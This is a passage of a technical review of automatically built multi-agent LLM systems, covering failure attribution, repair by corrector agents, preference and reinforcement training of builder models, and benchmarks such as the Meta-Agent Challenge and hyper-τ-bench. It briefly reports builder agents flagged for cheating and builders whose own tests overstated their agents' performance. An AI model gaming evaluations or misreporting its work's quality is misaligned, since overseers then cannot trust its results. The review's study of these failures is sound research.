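Logs usually contain only what each agent produced. Chen and colleagues improved the results by also recording what each agent received, its prompt and the design of the system. With the inputs, an investigator can tell whether the answerer ignored Gehry's birthplace or never received it. The corrector in MAS² gets the program and an error log, so it would often have to guess.

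Zheng and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points and the ranking of the models means little. Even strong models from 2026 still missed the faulty step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models may contain more information about the fault than their answers show. When prompted, Qwen 2.5 7B found the faulty step in at most 14% of the short logs, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found it in 48%. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, which the prompted model did not have, so it may partly have learned where faults usually occur. Still, the result suggests that with models of about this size, such as the builders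 in MAS², a trained corrector could perhaps do much better than a prompted one.

Knowing the right answer also helps a corrector find the faulty step. In Chen and colleagues' tests with full records, accuracy on the exact step fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the answer was withheld. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds the answer in most of its tests because people who diagnose real failures often don't have it. A corrector can use known answers during training, but not when it works on a user's new question.

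Faults in automatically built teams are also more scattered. Chen and colleagues found that the hand-designed systems mostly failed early, during planning, whereas CaptainAgent's teams failed at all stages of a run. A corrector for generated systems therefore can't check only the plan. Early faults can also be hard to recognise. In Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, the investigating model found 8% of the faulty steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

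### Is there a single faulty step?

These scores assume that each failure has one correct diagnosis. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure in 289 runs. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of the marked steps, while 56.1% were marked by only one expert. For example, one expert may object that an agent wrote code before searching the web, while another finds that order acceptable.

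In and colleagues argue that models appear to be bad at this task only because the benchmarks accept a single answer. They scored models from 0 to 1 on how well each model's ranking of suspicious steps matched the experts' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on automatically built systems, compared with 0.31 for random guessing. On the longer runs of a hand-designed system, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for guessing.

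This explains part of the poor results but probably not most of them. Annotators are more likely to disagree when they mark everything that contributed to a failure than when they name the one decisive step. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to name one step, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the decisive step is usually reasonably clear. A corrector also has to choose one repair to try first, even if several explanations are plausible.

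The definition of blame affects which repair seems right. Suppose the reader invents a birthplace and the planner, whose job includes judging the evidence, accepts it. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule, the reader is at fault because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the planner, because the system could still have recovered until the planner's check failed. Retrying the reader might fix this one answer, but improving the planner's check would also help with later mistakes by other agents, so it is the better repair for a system that people will reuse.

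Reusing a design also lets a builder collect many failed runs before changing it, and rely on the total failures attributed to each agent rather than on single diagnoses. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that diagnoses of single runs were often wrong, but all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in Magentic-One caused the most failures overall. MAS² builds a new system for each question, so its corrector has only one run to learn from.

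### What the corrector may change

A corrector that is allowed to change more can fix more faults, but it can also do more damage if its diagnosis is wrong. The prompt printed in MAS² allows the corrector to change only the code that runs the workflow. Meta-Agent can retry one agent, rerun an earlier one or redesign part of the team. Neither system waits for a person to approve the repair.

The two systems also differ in where they restart. After a repair, MAS² resumes from the current state of the run. That saves money if a search engine has just crashed, but if the reader reported a wrong birthplace ten steps ago, the mistake stays in the collected evidence. Meta-Agent reruns the agent that made the mistake and then the agent whose output failed. This is safer if the system has found the right agent.

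A repair can miss the fault even when the error log names the exact line. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model chooses among three programs, and the operator that looks up the choice in a table crashes if the choice is empty. After the call to this operator, the corrector added a test that selects the first program if the choice is empty. But another empty choice would crash the operator before the test runs. The repaired system works only if the model happens to choose properly the next time, so it does no better than a plain restart. Catching the error during the call would have fixed the problem.

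Replaying the failed call with the same empty choice would have exposed this at once. *DoVer* (2025) uses such tests systematically. It forms a hypothesis about the fault, changes the run at that point and reruns it to see whether the change helps. This suits the definition of a decisive error, which depends on what would have happened after a correction. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, replay raised accuracy in finding the faulty step by only three points.

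Replay also requires the system to save its state as it runs, and *DoVer* reports that adding this to existing systems took considerable engineering work. Replay is safest for actions such as searches, because repeating a step that sent an email or deleted a file could do harm.

### Correctors with the generator's blind spots

A corrector is most useful when it catches faults the generator missed, which is less likely if both come from the same model. In MAS², all three builders are versions of Qwen3-8B. In Xu and Tai's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini plans the team, writes the agents, does the work and checks it.

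The six-agent calculation shows roughly how much this could reduce the benefit of checking. Suppose the checker misses many of the errors the agents tend to make, catching 40% instead of 80%, and a retry fixes only half of those it catches. Even with no false rejections, each step then succeeds 96% of the time, and the team succeeds 78.3% of the time. The team's success rate was 93% in the perfectly independent version and 73.5% with no checker, so about three-quarters of the benefit is lost.

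A study by In and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that the concern is justified. When one model diagnosed the same failure several times, its answers differed much less than those of different models. Combining models also improved the diagnoses. The best single model, sampled three times, scored 0.44 on the hand-designed system and 0.79 on the automatically built ones. The best mixtures of three models, each sampled once, scored 0.50 and 0.82, and combinations of different model families did best. These tests measured how well models diagnose other systems' failures. A direct test would give the same faulty systems to a corrector from the generator's family and to one from another family, and compare how many faults each repaired.

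Ordinary code can avoid some of the problem. *Maat* checks messages between agents with fixed rules that work independently of the agents. One rule tests whether all required fields are present, and another tests whether names stay consistent across messages. The second rule might detect a change from the Guggenheim in Bilbao to the Guggenheim in New York, and it would give the same result every time.

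In Meta-Agent, the planner that designs the team also writes the contracts that the checkers enforce. If it overlooks the word "Bilbao" in the user's question, it may write contracts that ask only for the architect of "the Guggenheim". The agents could then answer with the architect of the New York building, and the checkers would approve every message because it met the contracts. To catch this, a different model or a person would have to compare the contracts with the original question before the run.

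## Training the builder team

Researchers can make a builder by prompting a strong off-the-shelf model, as in Xu and Tai's Meta-Agent, or by training a smaller one for the job, as in Wang and colleagues' MAS². Prompting takes no training data, and the builder improves whenever a better model comes out. But a prompted model learns from its past designs only if someone puts them in its prompt, and small models do the job badly without training. *FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that prompted open models often wrote faulty workflows when they had no hand-made design to start from. The 32-billion-parameter model used in *MAS-GPT* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2025) couldn't write an effective system until it was trained.

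The strongest evidence for training comes from *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to design workflows in about one GPU hour. The model writes a workflow in Python, receives the workflow's accuracy and some of its wrong answers, and revises it over ten rounds. On two sets of school mathematics problems, it found better workflows than GPT-4o did in the same role. Across seven other benchmarks, its workflows averaged 74.3, compared with 69.1 for the same framework without training and 66.9 for AFlow. Nearly half of the gain from training came from one benchmark, GSM Hard, where the score rose from 60.6 to 76.6.

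Nie and colleagues also report lower costs. Designing and testing a workflow on HumanEval cost $0.90 with their small designer and $1.30 with AFlow, though the $0.90 excludes the cost of the designer itself. Saving $0.40 is a poor reason to train a model that will design only one workflow, but a small designer saves much more in a system like MAS², which writes a new design for every question.

### Imitation, preferences and outcomes

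The simplest training method is imitation. Ye and colleagues collected more than 40 agent systems, some from earlier papers and some of their own, and ran every system on every training question. They grouped similar questions and gave each group the system that answered most of its questions correctly. A language model then adapted the system to each question and wrote a short explanation of the choice. They kept an adapted version only if it did no worse than the original, then trained their model on the resulting 11,442 pairs of questions and designs.

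Replacing the grouping with a random choice among the systems that had answered each question correctly lowered the score on MATH from 68.7% to 60.3%. A model has trouble learning what makes a design suitable if similar questions have very different designs.

With Llama-3-70B as the worker, MAS-GPT's designs averaged 65.5 over eight benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for a vote over several answers and 59.8 for a single call. Ye and colleagues had also used Llama-3-70B as the worker when they built the training data. With Qwen2.5-72B as the worker, MAS-GPT's lead over the best rival shrank to 0.1 points. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) notes that MAS-GPT has also done worse than methods that adapt a design when the question arrives, which fits its low scores in *EvoMAS*.

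Imitation uses only good designs, so the model never learns which ones to avoid. Preference training also uses bad designs. For *ScoreFlow*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter generator write eight workflows per question, ran them with GPT-4o-mini, and paired better workflows with worse ones for the same question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by making the better workflow more likely relative to the worse one.

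Scores from a few runs are noisy, so a small difference between two workflows may be luck. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore sample pairs of workflows for training in proportion to the cube of their score gap. A pair whose scores differ by 1 is 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose scores differ by 0.1. Each workflow's own score also affects how much weight it gets. Training runs for three rounds, and the improved generator from each round writes new workflows for the next.

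They tested several training methods with the same generator and workers. These are the averages over six benchmarks:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the better workflows | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | 81.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 83.2 |
| ScoreFlow's score-weighted DPO | 85.3 |

AFlow averaged 80.6, and a direct call to GPT-4o-mini averaged 76.0. Learning from pairs scored about two points higher than imitation, and weighting by the scores added another two. The table doesn't show how well reinforcement learning on real outcomes would do, because a second model predicted the rewards in the reinforcement learning row.

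Gao and colleagues first trained FlowReasoner to imitate about 1,400 examples from the much larger DeepSeek R1. They then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several designs for a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward combined the share of tests the workflow passed with measures of its complexity and diversity. With o1-mini as the worker, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 81.9 on three coding benchmarks, compared with 71.4 for o1-mini alone. It had already reached 81.5 after imitation, so reinforcement learning added 0.4 points. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it added 1.6. The ten-point gap over o1-mini doesn't measure the effect of training alone, because FlowReasoner also revises its workflow for up to ten rounds using test results, which a single call to o1-mini doesn't get.

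Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning on stored attempts, because running every new workflow during training would be expensive. (The MAS² paper mistakenly describes this training as online.) A workflow earned a reward of 1 if it beat all earlier ones, 0.5 if it beat only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. They weighted each attempt by $\exp(r/0.4)$, where $r$ is its reward, so an attempt with a reward of 1 counted about 12 times as much as one with a reward of 0. The dataset had 212 records.

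Plain imitation of the same records averaged 67.7, slightly below the untrained version. FlowReasoner, by contrast, got nearly all of its improvement from imitation, probably because it copied a much stronger model. Nie and colleagues' records were the small designer's own attempts, including the bad ones, and rewards matter more when there is no strong model to copy.

### Collaborative Tree Optimization

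MAS² trains its three builders on preferences. Wang and colleagues' method, Collaborative Tree Optimization, collects examples for all three from one tree of attempts per question.

The question is the root. The generator writes four blueprints, and the implementer assigns models to each blueprint in two different ways, which gives eight runnable systems. If a run sets off the corrector, its repairs add further branches. Every path ends in a result, and each path $\tau$ gets a reward:

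$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \bar{C} / C(\tau) & \text{if the path succeeded} \\ 0 & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

$C(\tau)$ is the path's cost in model fees, and $\bar{C}$ is the average cost across all paths. A failed path receives no reward, and a successful path receives more reward the less it cost.

The rewards then pass back up the tree. Every decision, or node $v$, gets the average reward of the paths that run through it:

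$$V(v) = \frac{R(\tau_1) + \dots + R(\tau_n)}{n}$$

where $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ are those paths. Wherever two choices branch from the same point and have different values, they form a training example $(c, a_{\text{win}}, a_{\text{lose}}, \Delta V)$. Here $c$ is the information the builder had, $a_{\text{win}}$ and $a_{\text{lose}}$ are the better and worse choices, and $\Delta V$ is the gap between their values. Choices between blueprints train the generator, choices between model assignments train the implementer, and choices between repairs train the corrector.

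Each builder then learns by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta V \, \log \sigma\big(\beta \, (h(a_{\text{win}}) - h(a_{\text{lose}}))\big)\big], \qquad h(a) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c)}$$

$\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ is the probability that the model makes choice $a$ in situation $c$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the original Qwen3-8B, which stays fixed. $h(a)$ measures how much training has changed the probability of a choice, and is positive if the choice has become more likely. $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to that change. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples.

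Before training, the two models are identical, so $h$ is 0 for both choices, and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. Each example therefore initially adds about $0.69\,\Delta V$ to the loss. This amount falls as the winning choice becomes more likely relative to the losing one. The formula is ordinary DPO with each example's loss multiplied by $\Delta V$, so a choice that was much better than its rival affects training more than one that was slightly better. ScoreFlow uses the same idea.

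Wang and colleagues train each builder separately, making two passes over its training examples. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### A tree that rewards the worse blueprint

Suppose that for the opera house question the generator writes just two blueprints. Blueprint A answers mostly from memory, and blueprint B searches for both architects. The implementer assigns models to each in two ways, and no run needs repair. The figures are invented:

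| Run | Result | Cost | Cost ÷ average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first assignment | right | $0.02 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A, second assignment | wrong | $0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| B, first assignment | right | $0.06 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| B, second assignment | right | $0.04 | 1 | 1 |

The average cost is $0.04. Blueprint A's value is $(2 + 0)/2 = 1.0$ and B's is $(0.67 + 1)/2 \approx 0.83$. In the training example, A is the winner and B is the loser, with a gap of 0.17, so the generator learns to prefer a blueprint that was wrong half the time.

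A design that succeeds with probability $p$ and always costs $c$ has value $p\bar{C}/c$, so a design that succeeds one time in ten has a higher value than one that always succeeds if it costs less than a tenth as much.

This doesn't suit even users who care about money. A's two runs cost $0.06 in total and gave one right answer, while B's cost $0.10 and gave two, or $0.05 each. B is therefore cheaper per right answer, even for someone who can recognise a wrong answer and try again. The reward doesn't reflect this because every failure earns zero, however much it cost.

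An expensive failure can even strengthen the wrong lesson. If A's failed run had cost $4 instead of $0.04, the average cost in this tree would rise to $1.03, making all the successful runs look cheap and increasing A's lead over B from 0.17 to about 4.3. Averaging costs over many questions would reduce this effect.

Other rewards reverse the preference:

| Reward | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred |
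|---|---|---|---|
| Success divided by relative cost (MAS²) | 1.00 | 0.83 | A |
| Success only | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| Worth of a right answer minus cost, at $1 per right answer | $0.47 | $0.95 | B |
| The same, at $0.03 per right answer | −$0.015 | −$0.020 | A |

Subtracting the cost, as Yue and colleagues' formula does, requires someone to decide how much a right answer is worth. In this example, B scores higher if a right answer is worth more than 4 cents. Below that, A scores higher, but both designs cost more than their answers are worth, so the sensible choice is to run neither. Rewarding only success also puts B ahead, but a cheap correct design then scores no higher than an expensive one. A simple fix is to compare costs only between designs with the same success rate.

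The problem arises only when a cheap design sometimes works. If A had failed both times, its value would have been zero and B would have won. MAS²'s high scores also suggest that its generator didn't learn to write cheap, unreliable systems in general. But Wang and colleagues could measure how much accuracy is lost to the cost term by training a second generator with success as the only reward and comparing the two.

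### Which builder deserves the credit?

The two runs of blueprint A used different models, so A's wrong answer may have come from assigning a weak model to an important role in the second run, not from the blueprint itself. The tree still lowers A's value, and the generator learns from that value as though it measured only the blueprint. A successful repair, by contrast, raises the value of the blueprint that needed repairing.

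The implementer's examples are better because they come from comparisons within one blueprint. In the tree above, A's first assignment beats its second by 2 points, while B's second beats its first by only 0.33, so the example from A counts six times as much. But each value comes from a single run, and the same models might have given the opposite results on another try.

With only two runs per blueprint, the generator's examples are also noisy. A blueprint that works 75% of the time has a 44% chance of failing at least once in two runs.

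Training each builder separately on fixed data also creates a mismatch, because the data come from untrained builders. The untrained implementer assigned the models in the tree, so each blueprint's value depends on that implementer's choices. A blueprint that needs one strong model in the right place might do badly with the untrained implementer and well with the trained one, but its low value stays in the data. The implementer, meanwhile, trains on the untrained generator's blueprints but then has to work with the trained generator's. Wang and colleagues could reduce the mismatch by collecting new trees after each round of training, as ScoreFlow does with its single generator.

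To separate a plan from the luck of its execution, it helps to run the same plan several times. *MetaAgent-X* trains a designer and its workers on four designs per question with four runs each. The designer's credit for design $i$ is

$$\frac{\bar{R}_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\bar{R}_i$ is the design's average reward over its four runs, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages across the designs. Workers get credit according to how each run compares with all the runs for the question. If success were the only reward in the small tree above, the designer would get −1 for A and +1 for B. The workers in A's successful run would get the same positive credit as B's workers, even though A as a design lost.

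On two mathematics exams, this arrangement scored 40.0% and 33.3%, compared with 33.3% and 30.0% for eight designs with one run each. The difference is two problems on one exam and one on the other, and this arrangement also used twice as many runs per question. These results weakly support repeating runs, although the statistical argument for doing so is sound.

More precise methods change one thing and rerun the system. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates how the outcome would change without one agent's contribution. *COLLATOR* (2026) tests single design choices by editing one agent's role, capacity or links to other agents and crediting the change in reward to that edit. For MAS², this would mean keeping blueprint A and changing only the model in one role. The drawback is that these methods need extra runs.

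### Training designers and workers together

Training only the builders leaves the workers unchanged. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this approach as the cheapest, the most common, and the safest for assigning credit. Training builders and workers together can also improve the workers, but it is unstable without extra precautions.

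In *MetaAgent-X*, training the designer and workers at the same time was unstable. Rewards rose quickly and then collapsed, and the model often repeated meaningless text until it hit the length limit. Each role was adapting to the other while the other kept changing. Training them in alternating turns of 30 steps avoided the collapse.

| What the 8-billion-parameter model trained on | Mathematics | Coding |
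|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting point) | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| Then both roles at once | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Then the designer only | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Then the workers only | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| Then both in alternation | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Training only the designer, which is closest to what MAS² does, added about one point. Training only the workers added more, and in coding it produced most of the total gain. This supports the claim that fixed workers limit a designer, at least when the workers are small. MAS²'s workers are already much stronger than its builders, so they may limit the builders less.

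The trained designer also learned to use only one agent for some problems. It assigned a single agent to 55% of the problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, but to less than a fifth of those in the harder AIME exams, where it mostly added a critic.

*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang et al., 2026) presents FlowRight, a system that uses the record of a run to assign blame for failures. Each role loses credit in proportion to the share of its own steps that caused a failure. If a generator designed five steps and one of them caused the failure, its penalty is $-1/5$. The rest of the reward comes in stages, for output in the right format, a valid contribution, a run that finishes, and a correct answer, so a role can learn something even when the final answer is wrong. Assigning blame this way takes no extra runs, but the faulty step has to be identified from the record,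 which is hard when an agent returns a wrong fact without any sign of an error.

Guo and colleagues raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter system from 32.1% to 34.9% by training one role. Training a role that builds the workflow together with one that executes it raised the score only slightly more, to 35.2%. The broadest version, which trained several agents together, reached 37.1%. The team structure made a larger difference than the training, since a single agent with the same tools and computing budget scored 20.7%. That single agent was not trained, so the results don't show whether a trained team beats a trained single agent.

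Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, train a main agent that sends research tasks to sub-agents. It is a coordinator and doesn't build new agents, but it has the same credit problem. A sub-agent may correctly find Utzon's birthplace and still share the blame if the main agent then gives the wrong answer. Another may place Utzon's birth in Canada and share the credit if the main agent ignores the report. During training, a judge that knows the right answer therefore labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. If $A$ is the team's credit, the sub-agent's share is based on

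$$g = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if the report was helpful} \\ A & \text{if it was neutral} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it was harmful} \end{cases}$$

The rule removes credit from a harmful sub-agent when the team succeeds and blame from a helpful one when the team fails. It adds no reward, so a helpful report in a failed run receives zero rather than a bonus.

This raised accuracy on BrowseComp by 2.5 points compared with giving every agent the team's credit. It also shortened the critical path, which counts the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each batch, by 24.5%. The reward contained no cost term, so better credit assignment can evidently make a team more efficient by itself. This is one more reason to doubt that MAS² needs to divide its reward by cost.

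It is uncertain whether training the three builders of MAS² in turn, with new trees each time, would beat training them separately. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compared agents trained within a workflow with a model trained alone and then placed in every role of that workflow. Training within the workflow always helped, but the model trained alone did as well or better for voting teams and for coordinators with workers. Training within the workflow did better only for a pair with separate weights, in which one agent writes an answer and the other sends it back for revision. In MAS², the relationship between a system and its corrector is the most similar to that pair, so joint training may help most there.

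## Testing the result and working out whether it pays

An automatic builder is worth using only if the systems it builds beat what the user could get without it, such as a strong model working alone or a scaffold that an engineer wrote. Most papers so far mainly compare their builders with other automatic builders, which is an easier test. Two benchmarks from 2026 also include human-built systems, and a third tests newer models. In all three, the builder is a general coding agent such as Claude Code, not a trained team like MAS². The results therefore show how well current models can build agents, but not whether several builders do it better than one.

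### What a fair test needs

The final score should come from held-out tasks, which the builder never sees while designing the system. Leaks are easy to miss. In December 2025, the maintainers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which ranks customer-service agents, removed a scaffold because its file of worked examples contained test questions.

Held-out tasks matter even without a leak, because a builder that keeps the best of thirty designs partly selects for luck. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou ran three versions of a design search on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025). The winning designs averaged 75% to 77% on the questions used to choose them and 66% to 68% on new ones. Some of that drop may be because the new questions were harder, but reporting only the first set of scores would make the designs look about nine points better.

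The finished system should be run several times to show how much its answers vary, and the builder should be run several times to show how much its designs vary. Most papers repeat only the system's runs, and even those repeats can leave small differences unresolved. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the model Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1% (±2.0) in Claude Code and 80.4% (±2.3) in Terminus 2, a simpler scaffold from the benchmark's developers. Those margins are too wide to show which scaffold is better, so a two-point lead over a good hand-made scaffold is weak evidence that a builder's system is better.

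The systems should also use the same underlying model and have equal spending. If the target system makes ten model calls per question, the single model should also get ten calls, with its final answer chosen by a vote among the ten results. If the builder tunes its design on development questions, the engineer should be able to tune a prompt on them too. Differences in test software can also distort a comparison, so the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs every agent in the same software. It reports 21,730 runs with nine models.

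### The Meta-Agent Challenge

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a workspace, a model to build with and a deadline. Each agent writes a Python program whose main method, `solve`, takes a list of problems and returns answers. The agent can submit the program repeatedly to an evaluation service, which runs it on development problems and reports which answers were right. After the deadline, the finished program runs once on test problems that the agent has never seen.

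The benchmark has five domains. For mathematics, science and competitive programming, the builder had 12 hours, and its agent ran on Qwen3-8B. For software repair and command-line tasks, it had 24 hours, and its agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. A builder can't raise its score by choosing a stronger model, so any gain must come from the scaffold. The development and test questions differ. In science, for example, builders tuned their agents on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the test used GPQA Diamond.

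Lu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and open models from the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. Each model made three attempts in each domain it entered.

| Domain | Human baseline | Best builder's average | Builders above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 73.3% | 78.3% (Sonnet 4.6) | 2 of 7 |
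| Science (GPQA) | 59.7% | 57.2% (Opus 4.6) | 0 of 7 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 55.5% | 55.7% (Opus 4.6) | 1 of 7 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench) | 63.7% | 60.9% (Opus 4.7) | 0 of 9 |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | 32.6% | 39.3% (Opus 4.7) | 2 of 9 |

Only 5 of the 39 pairings of model and domain beat the human baseline. Claude models accounted for four of them and DeepSeek-v4-Pro for the other. Some of these wins were tiny. Opus 4.6 won in competitive programming by 0.2 points, although its attempts ranged from 50.8% to 58.5%. Only two of the five winning pairings, Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics and Opus 4.7 on the command line, beat every run of the baseline in all three attempts.

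The human baseline also differs by domain. For software repair and the command line, it is Terminus 2, a scaffold that engineers developed with care. For the other three domains, it appears to be a minimal agent with standard prompts, which Lu and colleagues describe as a lower bound. Most builders therefore spent up to 12 hours producing something worse than a minimal agent. The baseline for the two practical domains, however, is hard to beat. If it had been OpenHands, another established scaffold that Lu and colleagues ran, seven pairings would have won instead of five.

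The builders were also unreliable. In 13 of the 39 pairings, the standard deviation across the three attempts was above 10 percentage points, while the largest for any human baseline was 5.3 points. GPT-5.4's three software-repair agents scored 50.0%, 16.8% and 6.8%. Sonnet 4.6 built two science agents that scored over 56% and a third that scored zero. Opus 4.7 beat Terminus 2's average on software repair in two of its three attempts, but the third scored 53.6%, which pulled its average below the baseline.

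How much this matters depends on how people use the builder. Someone who can afford three builds and has good development questions to test them on can keep the best one, but a fair comparison has to count the cost of all three. Someone who builds once should expect an average result, with a real chance of getting an agent that barely works.

### What the better builders did

The best designs were simple. For mathematics, science and programming, the top agents generated several answers in parallel and chose one by vote, varied the prompts so the answers wouldn't all share the same mistake, and ran code to check calculations. None of them used tree search or divided the work between a planner and workers. The best software-repair and command-line agents were short loops in which one model called a few tools.

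These loops still contained useful details. The best software-repair agent, built by Opus 4.7, scored 65.2%. Before its first model call, it extracts the names of functions and classes from the bug report and searches the code for them. It blocks edits to test files, and when the model signals that it has finished, it checks that the code has changed and that the changed code is valid Python. The best command-line agent has a special tool for writing files, because ordinary shell commands can corrupt unusual characters. A builder that only arranges agents and messages would be unlikely to add any of these features.

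Lu and colleagues also looked for what predicted high scores. The two best predictors were a long total running time and long gaps between calls to the evaluation service. The number of calls predicted little. They conclude that good builders think for longer and test sparingly. That may be right, but they adjusted only for the difficulty of each domain, not for the model. If stronger models happen to work longer, the same pattern would appear even if the extra time made no difference. There is also an exception to the pattern, since on the command line Opus 4.7 scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.6 in 46% less time.

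Weak builders often settled for their first working program, or chose a poor approach and spent the remaining hours fixing small bugs in it. Many ignored the clock until the deadline cut them off. Some of the agents they built had the same fault, keeping all their answers in memory until the end, so when time ran out during the test, they returned nothing and scored zero. Saving each answer as it arrived would have prevented this. Lu and colleagues also flagged five attempts for cheating, none of which raised a test score.

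### Building from a company's records

The Meta-Agent Challenge gives the builder a clear task and a scoring service. A company that wants a customer-service agent usually has neither. Its rules are scattered across handbooks, emails and spreadsheets, and some are known only to employees. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, released hyper-τ-bench in September 2026 to test agent-building under these conditions. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

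The builder receives a simulated company's records, which can include screenshots and recorded calls. It can also access the company's booking or account system through an API, an interface for other programs. In some tasks, it can question a simulated client who knows rules that the records omit, or it inherits a flawed earlier agent. In others, the API has hidden faults. The builder has up to eight hours and must write its own tests, because it gets no scores from the real test.

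Simulated customers then talk to the finished agent. A conversation counts as a success if the agent leaves the company's database in the right state and tells the customer what they need to know. The agent also has a budget, and the final score is

$$S = \max\left(0,\ \bar{r} - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar{c}}{b} - 1\right)\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average success rate, $\bar{c}$ the average cost of a conversation and $b$ the budget per conversation. An agent that overspends by 10% loses 10 points. One builder's own tests showed a success rate of 49% at three times the budget. It submitted the agent anyway and scored zero.

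| Builder | All 53 tasks | Airline | Retail | Banking | Build time | Build cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 23.9% | 55.9% | 72.8% | 5.9% | 216 min | $42.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol in Codex | 22.0% | 49.8% | 59.2% | 9.0% | 48 min | $18.20 |
| GPT-5.6-terra in Codex | 18.0% | 44.5% | 46.6% | 6.9% | 30 min | $7.00 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 17.9% | 43.8% | 52.1% | 6.0% | 360 min | $15.10 |
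| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 16.1% | 42.3% | 49.1% | 4.4% | 206 min | $13.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 14.9% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 3.2% | 236 min | $30.00 |
| Expert with a model | 82.2% | 82.3% | 84.0% | 79.8% | | |

The 23.9% score mostly reflects banking, which supplies 35 of the 53 tasks and has rules containing 2,969 separate facts, compared with 85 for the airline. Opus 5 scored 48.2% on telecom, the fourth domain. If all four domains had equal weight, Opus 5 would score about 46% and the expert about 85%, which is still a large gap.

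The 82.2% also came from an engineer who had advantages the builders lacked. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* announcement says the engineer had "deep context" and worked with a model of the same class. According to Shi and colleagues, the engineer had helped write the benchmark and worked from the correct rules, which the builders had to recover from the records. The score shows that good agents are possible within the budgets. It doesn't measure how much better people are at the whole job, because recovering the rules is the hardest part and the engineer skipped it. A fair comparison would give an engineer who had never seen the rules the same files, client and deadline as the builders. In the largest banking tasks, that engineer would have eight hours for about 1,700 files, or about 17 seconds per file.

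Shi and colleagues ran each builder once per task because a full set costs about $3,000 at Opus 5's prices. The order of the top two builders could easily change in a second run.

### Why these builders failed

On the largest banking tasks, each builder opened fewer than 80 of the 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. The resulting agents passed 1.1% of the test conversations. When a customer asked one of them to recommend a credit card, it replied that it had no verified list of the bank's cards. Keyword search works well for finding a function in a program but badly for learning company rules, because a builder can't search for an exception it doesn't know about. A team of builders might do better, since twenty agents could each read 85 files, but Shi and colleagues didn't test a team organised that way.

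The builders also rarely asked the client questions. In tasks where the client alone knew 20 to 25 requirements, they asked at most four. One builder searched three times for a memo that set a minimum deposit, decided that the missing information was part of the task, and submitted its agent. The client would have given the figure, $2,500, if asked. Agents whose builders asked nothing averaged 16%, and those whose builders asked at least four questions averaged 50%. Easier tasks or builders that were more careful in general may explain some of this difference. But Sierra found the same pattern among tasks on which the expert scored at least 95%. In those tasks, builds with no questions scored 5%, those with one question 15%, and those with two 25%.

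The builders' own tests made their agents look better than they were. In one retail task, GPT-5.6-sol finished in 18 minutes with all ten of its tests passing. The agent it built scored 59.7% with the real customers, against 85.8% for the expert's version, because many customers needed rules that the tests didn't cover. A builder that misunderstands a rule will also usually repeat the mistake in its test.

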